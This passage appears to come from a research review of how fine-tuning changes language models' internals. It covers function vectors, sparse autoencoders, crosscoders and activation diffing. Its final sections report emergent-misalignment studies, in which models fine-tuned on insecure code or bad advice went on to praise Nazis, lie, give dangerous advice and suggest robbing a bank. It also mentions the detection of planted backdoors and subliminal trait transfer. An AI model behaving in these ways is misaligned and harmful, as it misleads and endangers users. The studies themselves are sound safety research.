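In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) also found that old abilities survive fine-tuning, in small models whose training they fully controlled. In one experiment, they trained a model to count letters in a string, and almost always asked it to count *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so it could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

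The model learned to do roughly that. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned model restored its ability to count *a* and made it worse at the new task. The researchers call such a thin, removable change a wrapper. This is more precise than calling fine-tuning superficial, because it predicts that a small deletion will bring back the old behaviour.

The finding depends on the learning rate and the data. Wrappers appeared most clearly when the learning rate was small and the data contained a shortcut such as "count *a* and add one". With a larger learning rate and no shortcut, fine-tuning could change which letters the model attended to.

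Jain and colleagues also trained models to write simple stories and then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. In one model, fine-tuning had reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, and 30 steps of training in the opposite direction raised it to 56%. The same number of steps raised the share from 12% to 31% in a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. The training loss is stronger evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the controls.

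Both studies are early, and in both the original model already had an ability close to the one fine-tuning required. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA on five arithmetic tasks that the pretrained model did badly, and traced its circuits during training. The circuits kept most of their components, but the connections between components changed at two to three times the rate of the components themselves. They conclude that fine-tuning formed new circuits, whereas earlier studies had found only additions to old ones.

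Part of this difference comes from how the studies count changes. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its important connections does, so connections will usually change more than components. It is also unclear what a circuit represents in a model that mostly fails at the task. Even so, the result is consistent with the entity-tracking study, where LLaMA-7B scored far above chance before fine-tuning and so already had a working circuit to strengthen.

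### Induction heads before and after post-training

Neither counting letters nor tracking boxes is few-shot learning. Researchers most often credit that ability to two other mechanisms, induction heads and function vectors.

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a prompt contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head attends to the earlier B, which makes B a more likely next token. To measure this, researchers repeat a random sequence of $N$ tokens and average the attention that each token in the second copy gives to the token after its first occurrence:

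$$\text{induction score} = \frac{\alpha(N+1,\,2) + \alpha(N+2,\,3) + \dots + \alpha(2N-1,\,N)}{N-1}.$$

Here $\alpha(p, q)$ is the attention from position $p$ to position $q$, so a perfect induction head would score 1.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, compared the average score across attention heads in four base models and their instruct versions. The average fell from 0.34 to 0.31 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.50 in Mistral 7B, rose from 0.45 to 0.48 in Gemma 2 9B, and stayed at 0.26 in Qwen2.5 7B. Post-training therefore had no consistent effect on the average, though an average can hide changes in individual heads. These averages are also surprisingly high for a specialised mechanism, since a typical head in Mistral would have to give half its attention to one token among more than a thousand.

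Removing heads shows their importance more directly. In Llama and Qwen, Bajaj and colleagues used few-shot prompts in which each example was a list of 14 letters followed by a copy of the list. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores harmed copying more than removing random heads did. But copying a list only requires repeating a pattern, which isn't enough to complete a prompt that pairs countries with capitals.

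### Function vectors through the stages of post-training

A function vector carries the task that the examples show. Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, describe how to extract one:

1. Give the model few-shot prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital, and average each attention head's output at the final token.
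2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the right pairing.
3. Patch one head's average output into the run with shuffled answers, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Choose the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task.

The result for task $t$ is

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar a_h^{\,t},$$

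where $A$ is the set of chosen heads. If a researcher adds the vector for capitals to the model's activations while it reads "Egypt", the model may answer "Cairo" without any examples in the prompt.

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to written instructions, using irrelevant text as the uninformative baseline. They applied both versions to the OLMo 2 7B base model and to its checkpoints after SFT, preference training and the final reinforcement learning. Function vectors from examples worked at all four stages. Vectors from instructions worked less well in the base model, improved after SFT and again after preference training, and changed little after reinforcement learning.

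Other recent comparisons of these mechanisms mostly use released instruct models, so they do not isolate the effect of SFT. The OLMo 2 comparison does, and its result matches FLAN's scores, where fine-tuning greatly improved answers from an instruction alone and changed few-shot scores much less. SFT seems to have strengthened the mechanism the model uses to identify a task from instructions without removing the one it uses to identify a task from examples. The comparison may understate the effect of instruction data, though, because OLMo 2's base model had already been trained on some of it.

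The base models could also carry out tasks that they could not easily infer from instructions. Adding an instruct model's instruction vector to its base version brought accuracy close to the instruct model's in three base models, but in the Llama 3.2 models accuracy hardly changed or fell slightly. The two kinds of vector depend mostly on different heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, they shared only four of their top 20 heads, both before and after post-training.

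Several studies of released instruct models also suggest that post-training strengthens existing mechanisms:

- In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), adding a function vector worked better in instruct models than in base models, by an average of 21 percentage points for Llama, 9 for Gemma and 7 for Mistral.
- *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that the heads it links to task representations largely overlap in base and instruct models, but that instruct models have more of them for most tasks.
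- *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B responds to an answer suggested in the prompt. Of the ten most important early heads, seven were the same in the base and instruct versions, and the instruct version's top ten had more than twice the effect they had in the base model.

The last comparison exaggerates the increase because its heads were chosen for their strength in the instruct version. Across all the early heads, the fitted slope was only 1.33.

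Fine-tuning may also change where a mechanism is located. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that useful heads may move to later layers. The base models' prompts included ten examples and the fine-tuned models' prompts included none, so some of the shift could come from the prompts.

### Function vectors and forgetting

Narrow fine-tuning can do much more damage. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned post-trained models on one Super-NaturalInstructions task after another. They then tested the models on four general tasks, with five examples in the prompt and with none. The table gives the change in average score, in points.

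| Starting model | Classification tasks: zero-shot | Classification tasks: 5 examples | Generation tasks: zero-shot | Generation tasks: 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −4.48 | −19.60 | −3.35 | −9.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | −5.20 | −8.60 | −10.70 | −16.26 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −0.75 | −5.87 | −5.18 | −12.71 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | +2.38 | −4.90 | −5.13 | −12.18 |

Fine-tuning harmed few-shot performance more than zero-shot performance in every case. Before fine-tuning, examples raised the average score of Llama 2 7B Chat by about four points. After training on classification tasks, examples lowered it by about 11 points. Because the chat model had already been fine-tuned, this comparison isolates the effect of additional supervised fine-tuning, not the effect of a base model's first round.

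Jiang and colleagues describe few-shot learning as inferring a task $\theta$ from the examples $D$ and then doing it:

$$p(y \mid D, x) = \int p(y \mid \theta, x)\, p(\theta \mid D, x)\, d\theta.$$

The model can therefore fail either because it has lost the ability to do the task or because it infers the wrong task. The researchers argue for the second explanation. Adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag raised the fine-tuned model's score by an average of 7.3 points in one series. In another, subtracting the vector of the most recently trained task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. They conclude that new functions had overshadowed the old ones without overwriting them.

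These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried adding the vector at five layers and reported the best result. The vector could also be restoring the expected answer format, which would make this a case of format specialisation. Fine-tuning also changed the mechanism to some extent, since the set of heads with the largest effects shifted.

The researchers also tried to prevent forgetting by penalising changes in the function-vector heads during training and keeping the model's predictions close to those it made with the vector added. After training on the classification tasks this way, Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 53.2 on a larger set of tests with examples in the prompt, compared with 27.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 54.4 before fine-tuning. It also learned the new tasks slightly better than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Penalising changes in randomly chosen heads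 instead would show whether the benefit depends on choosing the function-vector heads.

### The random-text control

Some researchers compare activations directly, without patching, by measuring how far examples move them. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) uses the term "distortion hypothesis" for the idea that examples do damage by pushing the activations away from the right answer. Larger shifts should then go with larger losses.

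He tested 12 open-weight models on classifying Ukrainian news and predicting the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases. Two did not give valid answers. For the other ten, examples raised accuracy by an average of 23.9 points on news and 3.4 on legal text. He measured the shift as one minus the cosine similarity between a model's activations with and without examples, at the position where it gives its answer.

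The few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the zero-shot ones, and a longer prompt can change the activations whatever it contains. Ovcharov therefore replaced the examples with random text of the same length and subtracted the shift it caused:

$$\Delta_{\text{content}} = \text{shift}_{\text{examples}} - \text{shift}_{\text{random text}}.$$

| Model | Shift with examples | Shift with random text | Difference | Gain on news (points) |
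|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | +23.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 | +37.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | −2.5 |

Random text also produces most of Llama 3.3 70B's shift, so without the control, Llama seems to react as strongly to the examples as Qwen3 8B does. Across the ten models, those with a larger difference tended to gain more on news (rank correlation 0.65), which is the opposite of what the distortion hypothesis predicts.

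Ovcharov says that the control reversed the relation between shift and benefit, but his results show that it only strengthened a relation that was already positive. The rank correlation calculated from his table is about 0.4 before the subtraction. He also attributes 40% to 79% of the shift to length, but only three of the 12 models in his table fall in that range. The correlation of 0.65 is also fragile, since it drops to 0.50 without Granite.

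The evidence of harm is weaker still. Llama's accuracy fell by five of 204 items on news and two of 196 on legal text, and neither drop is statistically significant. When Ovcharov blocked the model's attention to the examples, accuracy on news rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, a gain of seven items. He tested this on only one model, which he had compressed to 4-bit precision.

Random text also differs from real examples in more than meaning, since it has no grammar and an unusual mix of words. Ovcharov suggests adding controls with shuffled examples or wrong labels, which would keep the prompt's length and vocabulary but remove the correct pairing, much as shuffled answers do in function vector extraction.

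All 12 models in the study were instruct or distilled models, so it does not show how fine-tuning changed their response to examples. Testing that would require comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, with the random-text control in both runs. Fine-tuning might change how strongly activations respond to any long prompt, and without the control, a researcher could mistake that for a change in few-shot learning.

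## Comparing activations before and after chat tuning

Activation patching works best when researchers already have a task in mind, such as tracking boxes. If they don't know what fine-tuning changed, they first need a readable list of the differences between the two models.

### From weights to features

The most direct way to compare the models is to subtract each weight in the base model from its counterpart in the tuned model. For a model like Gemma 3 1B, this gives about a billion numbers, most of them small. They are hard to interpret by themselves, because the effect of a changed weight depends on the activations it multiplies. Suppose a unit computes $2x_1 + 3x_2$ before fine-tuning and $2x_1 + 4x_2$ after it. Fine-tuning changes the unit's output only when $x_2$ is not zero, and the weight differences don't show which texts make it nonzero.

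Single numbers in an activation are also hard to interpret, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts lie along overlapping directions.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Google's dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models compute

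$$z = \text{JumpReLU}_\tau\big((h - b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, which has 1,152 numbers in Gemma 3 1B. The vector $z$ has up to 262,144 entries, called features or latents, and nearly all of them are zero. JumpReLU leaves an entry unchanged if it is above that feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $\hat h$ is the reconstructed activation. The training objective favors close reconstructions with few active features.

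Suppose a dictionary has the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $(3, 4)$ equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and also 5 times the third. Both are exact, but training favours using the third direction alone because that takes one feature instead of two. Researchers then label the feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

### Similar activations, different features

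Chopra used these dictionaries to compare Gemma 3 1B IT before and after SFT on each of four tasks. He ran both versions on held-out items from the same task and measured the cosine similarity at each token between the two versions' activations and between their features. The table gives the results at the end of training for an early and a late layer out of 26.

| Task (training items) | Layer 7: activations | Layer 7: features | Layer 22: activations | Layer 22: features |
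|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (2,000) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school maths (2,000) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (2,000) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools (50) | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives the lowest feature similarity as 0.509, not 0.557, but the gap is large with either figure. Chopra concludes that stable activations hide substantial changes in meaning.

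Thresholds alone can produce a gap of this size. In the example below, each of three features takes one number from the activation as its input and has a threshold of 5.

| | Activation | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (6, 5.2, 4.8) | (6, 5.2, 0) |
| After fine-tuning | (6, 4.8, 5.2) | (6, 0, 5.2) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.998 | 0.571 |

Two numbers in the activation changed by 0.4, which was enough to switch one feature off and another on. The later layers take the activation as input, not the features, so this small change might have little effect on the output. Low feature similarity therefore does not show that fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour much.

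The fixed vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ may add to the gap. The autoencoder subtracts it before computing features, but the cosine similarity of the activations includes it. Suppose the activation is $(10, 2, 0)$ before fine-tuning and $(10, 0, 2)$ after it. Their cosine similarity is 0.96. If $b_{\text{dec}}$ is $(10, 0, 0)$, subtracting it leaves $(0, 2, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$, which have a similarity of zero.

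Chopra doesn't report a control to show how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning. One such control would be to add random noise to the original activations until their similarity to the noise-free versions fell to 0.960, then measure feature similarity. If that also fell to about 0.56, the drop would reflect the dictionary's sensitivity to any change of that size.

### The fit of the dictionary

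Chopra argues that because the dictionary stays fixed, any change in the features must come from the model. But Google trained the dictionary on the original model's activations, so it may fit the tuned model less well. If so, the features would describe the tuned model less accurately, and part of the apparent drift would be error.

The usual check measures how much of the variance in the activations the dictionary fails to reconstruct. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) ran this check on copies of Gemma 3 1B with some weights removed. The official dictionary missed 1.1% of the variance in the intact model. With half the weights removed, it missed 2.4% under one method of choosing them and 7.7% under another. The second method also cut the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. A dictionary can thus still reconstruct most of the variance after large changes to a model, but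 how much depends on the change. Chopra does not report this measure for his tuned models.

Dictionaries for late layers may be the most fragile after fine-tuning. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries from the base model transferred well to the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest. Chopra's largest drops are also at the deepest layer he tested. He cites a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues as evidence that dictionaries are fragile after fine-tuning, though according to the post's title they "(usually) transfer between base and chat models".

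In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tune the base model's dictionary as the model changes, instead of keeping it fixed, and look at which features change.

Chopra also tried to name the features that fine-tuning disrupts. He found the main directions in which activations had moved, pushed the original activations along them, and recorded which features switched on or off. He took machine-written descriptions of these features from a public database and used GPT-5.4-mini to sort them into seven groups. Training on language inference switched only ten features at layer 22, four of which were related to code.

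His claim that safety training mainly affects early layers is even weaker. It is based on 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The method keeps the top ten features for each unusual direction, so these totals reflect only three unusual directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. All the results come from one small instruct model.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids favouring the original model by learning one dictionary from both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. For a text $x$, each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j(x)$, but a separate direction in each model:

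$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

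A feature whose vector has length 1 in the chat model and 0.05 in the base model gets a score of 0.975. Later work classifies a feature as chat-only if its score is above 0.9, base-only if it is below 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear clusters, with four to five thousand exclusive to each model, but most of these exclusive features had no obvious meaning.

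In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared features, often in unrelated contexts. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary, because a shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive one has to cover more material to be worth including. In simulations with known features, the pattern appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450.

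### Shared features that look chat-only

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found a more serious problem. Many features that crosscoders mark as chat-only are present in the base model too. The cause is the L1 penalty, which keeps the features sparse by adding to the loss

$$\mu\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

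This can go wrong in two ways. In complete shrinkage, a concept is present in the base model but weaker than in the chat model, and the penalty removes its base direction. Suppose the feature has strength 1 and the concept contributes an amount $b$ to the base activation. Training minimises $(b-d)^2 + \mu d$, where $d$ is the length of the base direction. The minimum is at $d = b - \mu/2$, or at zero if $b$ is smaller than $\mu/2$. With $\mu = 0.4$, a concept that contributes 0.15 gets a length of zero.

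In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. The L1 penalty doesn't prevent this because it is the same in both cases. At strength $\alpha$, with directions of length 1, the penalty is $\alpha(1+1)$ for a shared feature and $\alpha(1+0) + \alpha(0+1)$ for the two separate features.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and ask how much of its chat direction would best help to reconstruct the base model's activations:

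$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2.$$

They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. If the concept is present in the chat model whenever the feature is active, and is present at the same strength in the base model 80% of those times, the ratio is about 0.8. A ratio near zero means the feature really is specific to the chat model. Repeating the test on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its leftover error shows which problem occurred, because decoupling leaves the concept in the reconstruction and shrinkage leaves it in the error.

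To fix this, they replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts. A concept split into two features counts twice toward that number, so training favors a single shared feature. In the table, a chat-only feature counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Base and chat pair | L1: chat-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only | BatchTopK: false |
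|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |

BatchTopK puts fewer features on its chat-only lists, but for Gemma it produced 301 features with a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 under L1. At least 167 of the 301 were not on its chat-only list, so comparing lengths still misses features that the ratio test finds.

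### Chat features with causal evidence

Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features affect the output. They added a set $S$ of features to the base model's activations in Gemma's middle layer,

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}},$$

and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the predictions differed from the real chat model's by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical.

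The 3,176 BatchTopK features were ranked by how chat-specific they looked, based on the lengths of their decoder vectors. Near the start of a response, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the base and chat models, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking failed to identify the features that mattered for closing the gap.

Using every feature in the crosscoder's dictionary closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response, but only 59% over whole responses. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses. A list of the crosscoder's features therefore leaves out much of what makes the chat model behave differently.

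Many of the surviving features are easy to interpret. Some respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, or requests for a summary. The clearest evidence for individual features comes from two related to refusal, one active on requests for harmful instructions and the other on stereotypes. The researchers added each to the chat model's activations on the question "How do I make cheese?" The first made the model say that it could not give instructions for making cheese at home, and the second made it warn about stereotypes, but in both cases it went on to discuss cheese-making.

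About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat template tokens. Copying the chat model's activations at only those tokens worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. This fits the finding by Wang, Bai and colleagues that removing the template restored much of the recall that instruct models had lost.

A chat-only feature may be a concept learned in chat tuning or an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts, and the method cannot distinguish the two. Gemma's chat version was also trained with reinforcement learning, so these features can't be attributed to SFT alone.

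### Dictionaries of differences

Some of the same researchers soon questioned whether crosscoders were the best tool. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$, so its dictionary only had to describe what had changed. The autoencoder closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A much smaller version with 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage did not come from having more features.

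Work from 2026 supports the same conclusion, though mostly in models with a narrow, deliberately planted change. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) found that a dictionary of differences detected a planted backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger) better than a crosscoder did. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) keeps the crosscoder but reserves some features for differences. This method found relevant features in all ten test models, while BatchTopK crosscoders found them in four or five.

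*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to unrelated models, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Those models differ in pretraining as well as post-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effects of fine-tuning.

### Applying the methods to few-shot learning

None of these comparisons explains a change in few-shot learning. Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders on web text and chat, where prompts with labelled examples are probably rare, and they focused on what the chat model had gained. A weaker ability to use examples might appear as a base-only feature, or as a shared feature whose direction had changed. They largely left both kinds of feature unexplored, and found only five base-only features with their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma.

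A direct test would compare a base model with a checkpoint that had only SFT, such as those for OLMo 2. Researchers could train a dictionary of differences on few-shot prompts with correct, flipped and arbitrary labels, then look for features that respond to how inputs and labels are paired. If removing such a feature's contribution from the tuned model made it follow flipped labels again, that would be causal evidence that the feature contributes to the change. The test would also need Ovcharov's random-text control.

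*PULSE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for features linked to how useful the examples in a prompt are. Comparing such features before and after SFT could show whether a tuned model still detects useful examples but uses them less.

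## Narrow fine-tuning, misleading data and readable traces

Nobody has a complete list of what chat tuning changes, so it is hard to check whether a comparison of activations has identified the changes correctly. Researchers can make this easier by fine-tuning a model on data about one subject, then testing whether a method recovers that subject. But two experiments from 2025 showed that even narrow training data are an unreliable guide to what a model has learned.

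### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. The replies in the training data contained security flaws that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. Afterwards, the models behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts.

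The experiment had two controls, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | Reply | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with code | Insecure code, no warning | Yes |
| Secure | Help with code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | Insecure code | No |

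The insecure and educational datasets have the same replies, so the flawed code alone cannot have caused the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the code in the educational data can be explained without assuming that the assistant means harm.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Both models had already been post-trained, so the experiment shows what additional supervised fine-tuning does to an instruct model.

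### A character from pretraining

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result and proposed an explanation. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

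The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active after fine-tuning. One of these features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. The researchers chose this feature from 1,000 candidates partly for its effect on behaviour, which probably makes the effect look somewhat stronger than it is. Even so, the effect appeared in models fine-tuned on several different subjects.

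Wang and colleagues conclude that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens those that make the training replies more probable. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of this. If $y$ is a reply,

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid y)}{P(\text{careful} \mid y)} = \frac{P(y \mid \text{malicious})}{P(y \mid \text{careful})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{careful})}.$$

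Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a malicious character rather than a careful one start at 1 to 1,000, and that the malicious character writes flawed code half the time and the careful one 1% of the time. Each flawed reply then multiplies the odds by 50, so after two replies they are 2.5 to 1. In the educational data, either character would write the insecure code because the user asked for it, so the odds hardly change. Giving more weight to the malicious character therefore lowers the fine-tuning loss when the flaws are unrequested but not in the educational data, although fine-tuning does not calculate these odds.

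### Misalignment that standard tests miss

The persona explanation doesn't predict which questions will bring out the malicious character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the effect is strongest on questions that resemble the training data. They averaged the starting model's activations over the training prompts to get a centre $\mu$, and gave each new prompt $x$ the distance

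$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \mu\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the starting model's activation at the end of the prompt. An automated grader then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evilness from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73.

The distance is less reliable for predicting misalignment on any single question. Li and colleagues calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and they report the layer where it was strongest. The distance also cannot fully explain misalignment. Misalignment fell when the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code without changing its content. It also fell when they rewrote insecure code as advice, although this should have brought the training data closer to the test questions.

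Dubiński and colleagues found a similar dependence on context when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On the standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. The researchers then added an instruction to write the answer inside a Python string, which resembles the layout of the training prompts. With this instruction, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up only 20% of the data. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 31.2%.

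These results make some earlier findings less reassuring. Wang and colleagues had found that mixtures of secure and insecure code caused misalignment only when about 75% of the code was insecure, and that 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, almost completely removed the misalignment. But they did not add coding cues to their test questions. When Dubiński and colleagues added such cues, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless conversations. That rate is low, but the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

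Models trained on the educational control data also gave some misaligned answers. When Dubiński and colleagues presented the test questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on this data did so 7.1% of the time. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the effect may depend on the model.

### Bad examples in a prompt

The odds calculation also applies to replies in a model's prompt. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2025) reports that narrow examples in a prompt can also make a model broadly misaligned. Broad misalignment therefore does not require changing the weights. A user can see and delete these examples, whereas the effect of fine-tuning persists in every later conversation with the model.

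Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on 2,000 questions that people had asked chatbots. The table gives averages for four models. The fine-tuned versions were trained on insecure code, and the few-shot prompts contained eight questions with openly evil answers.

| Method | Average evilness (0–100) | Correlation between distance and evilness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.68 | −0.745 |
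| Instruction to be evil | 49.94 | −0.082 |
| Eight evil examples in the prompt | 17.46 | +0.429 |

Only the fine-tuned models were consistently more evil on questions close to the insecure code. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from adopting an evil persona, but the comparison is too uneven to support that conclusion. They measured every distance from the insecure code, which the prompted models had never seen, so there was little reason to expect those models to behave worse near it. The averages also hide large differences between models. With the instruction to be evil, the correlation was −0.663 in an Olmo model and +0.693 in a Gemma model.

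The evil examples also covered general questions, not one narrow subject. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would need to put some of the insecure code in the prompt, fine-tune another copy of the model on the same items and measure distance from those items in both cases. Without such a test, the table shows that two very different sets of bad examples have different effects, which may be only partly due to the difference between prompting and fine-tuning.

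### Numbers that carry a preference

With emergent misalignment, someone who reads the training data can at least see that the code is bad. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues report that a model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In one case, a model learned to love cats by training on number sequences. They describe this as one model passing a trait to another through hidden signals in the data.

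Inspecting the dataset would be little use here, because it contains only numbers, but inspecting the model revealed more. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had learned to like cats from such data. They found signs of cats in its activations while it read the first few words of unrelated web pages. They could test their method on only one case of subliminal learning, because no other openly available model had a reliable preference of this kind.

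### Traces in the first five tokens

Some of these researchers had earlier compared base and chat models with crosscoders. Their new method is much simpler, and it doesn't require training a dictionary of features. They run the model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of web text, and subtract one set of middle-layer activations from the other. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they then average the difference over all the texts:

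$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\right).$$

Averaging tends to cancel out differences that depend on a text's subject, but it keeps a shift that fine-tuning produces on every text.

The researchers translate this vector into words using a small few-shot prompt in which each example is a token followed by a copy of itself. They insert the vector at the last position and see which tokens the model predicts next. For the cat-loving model, the top ten predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across the models they studied, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning data.

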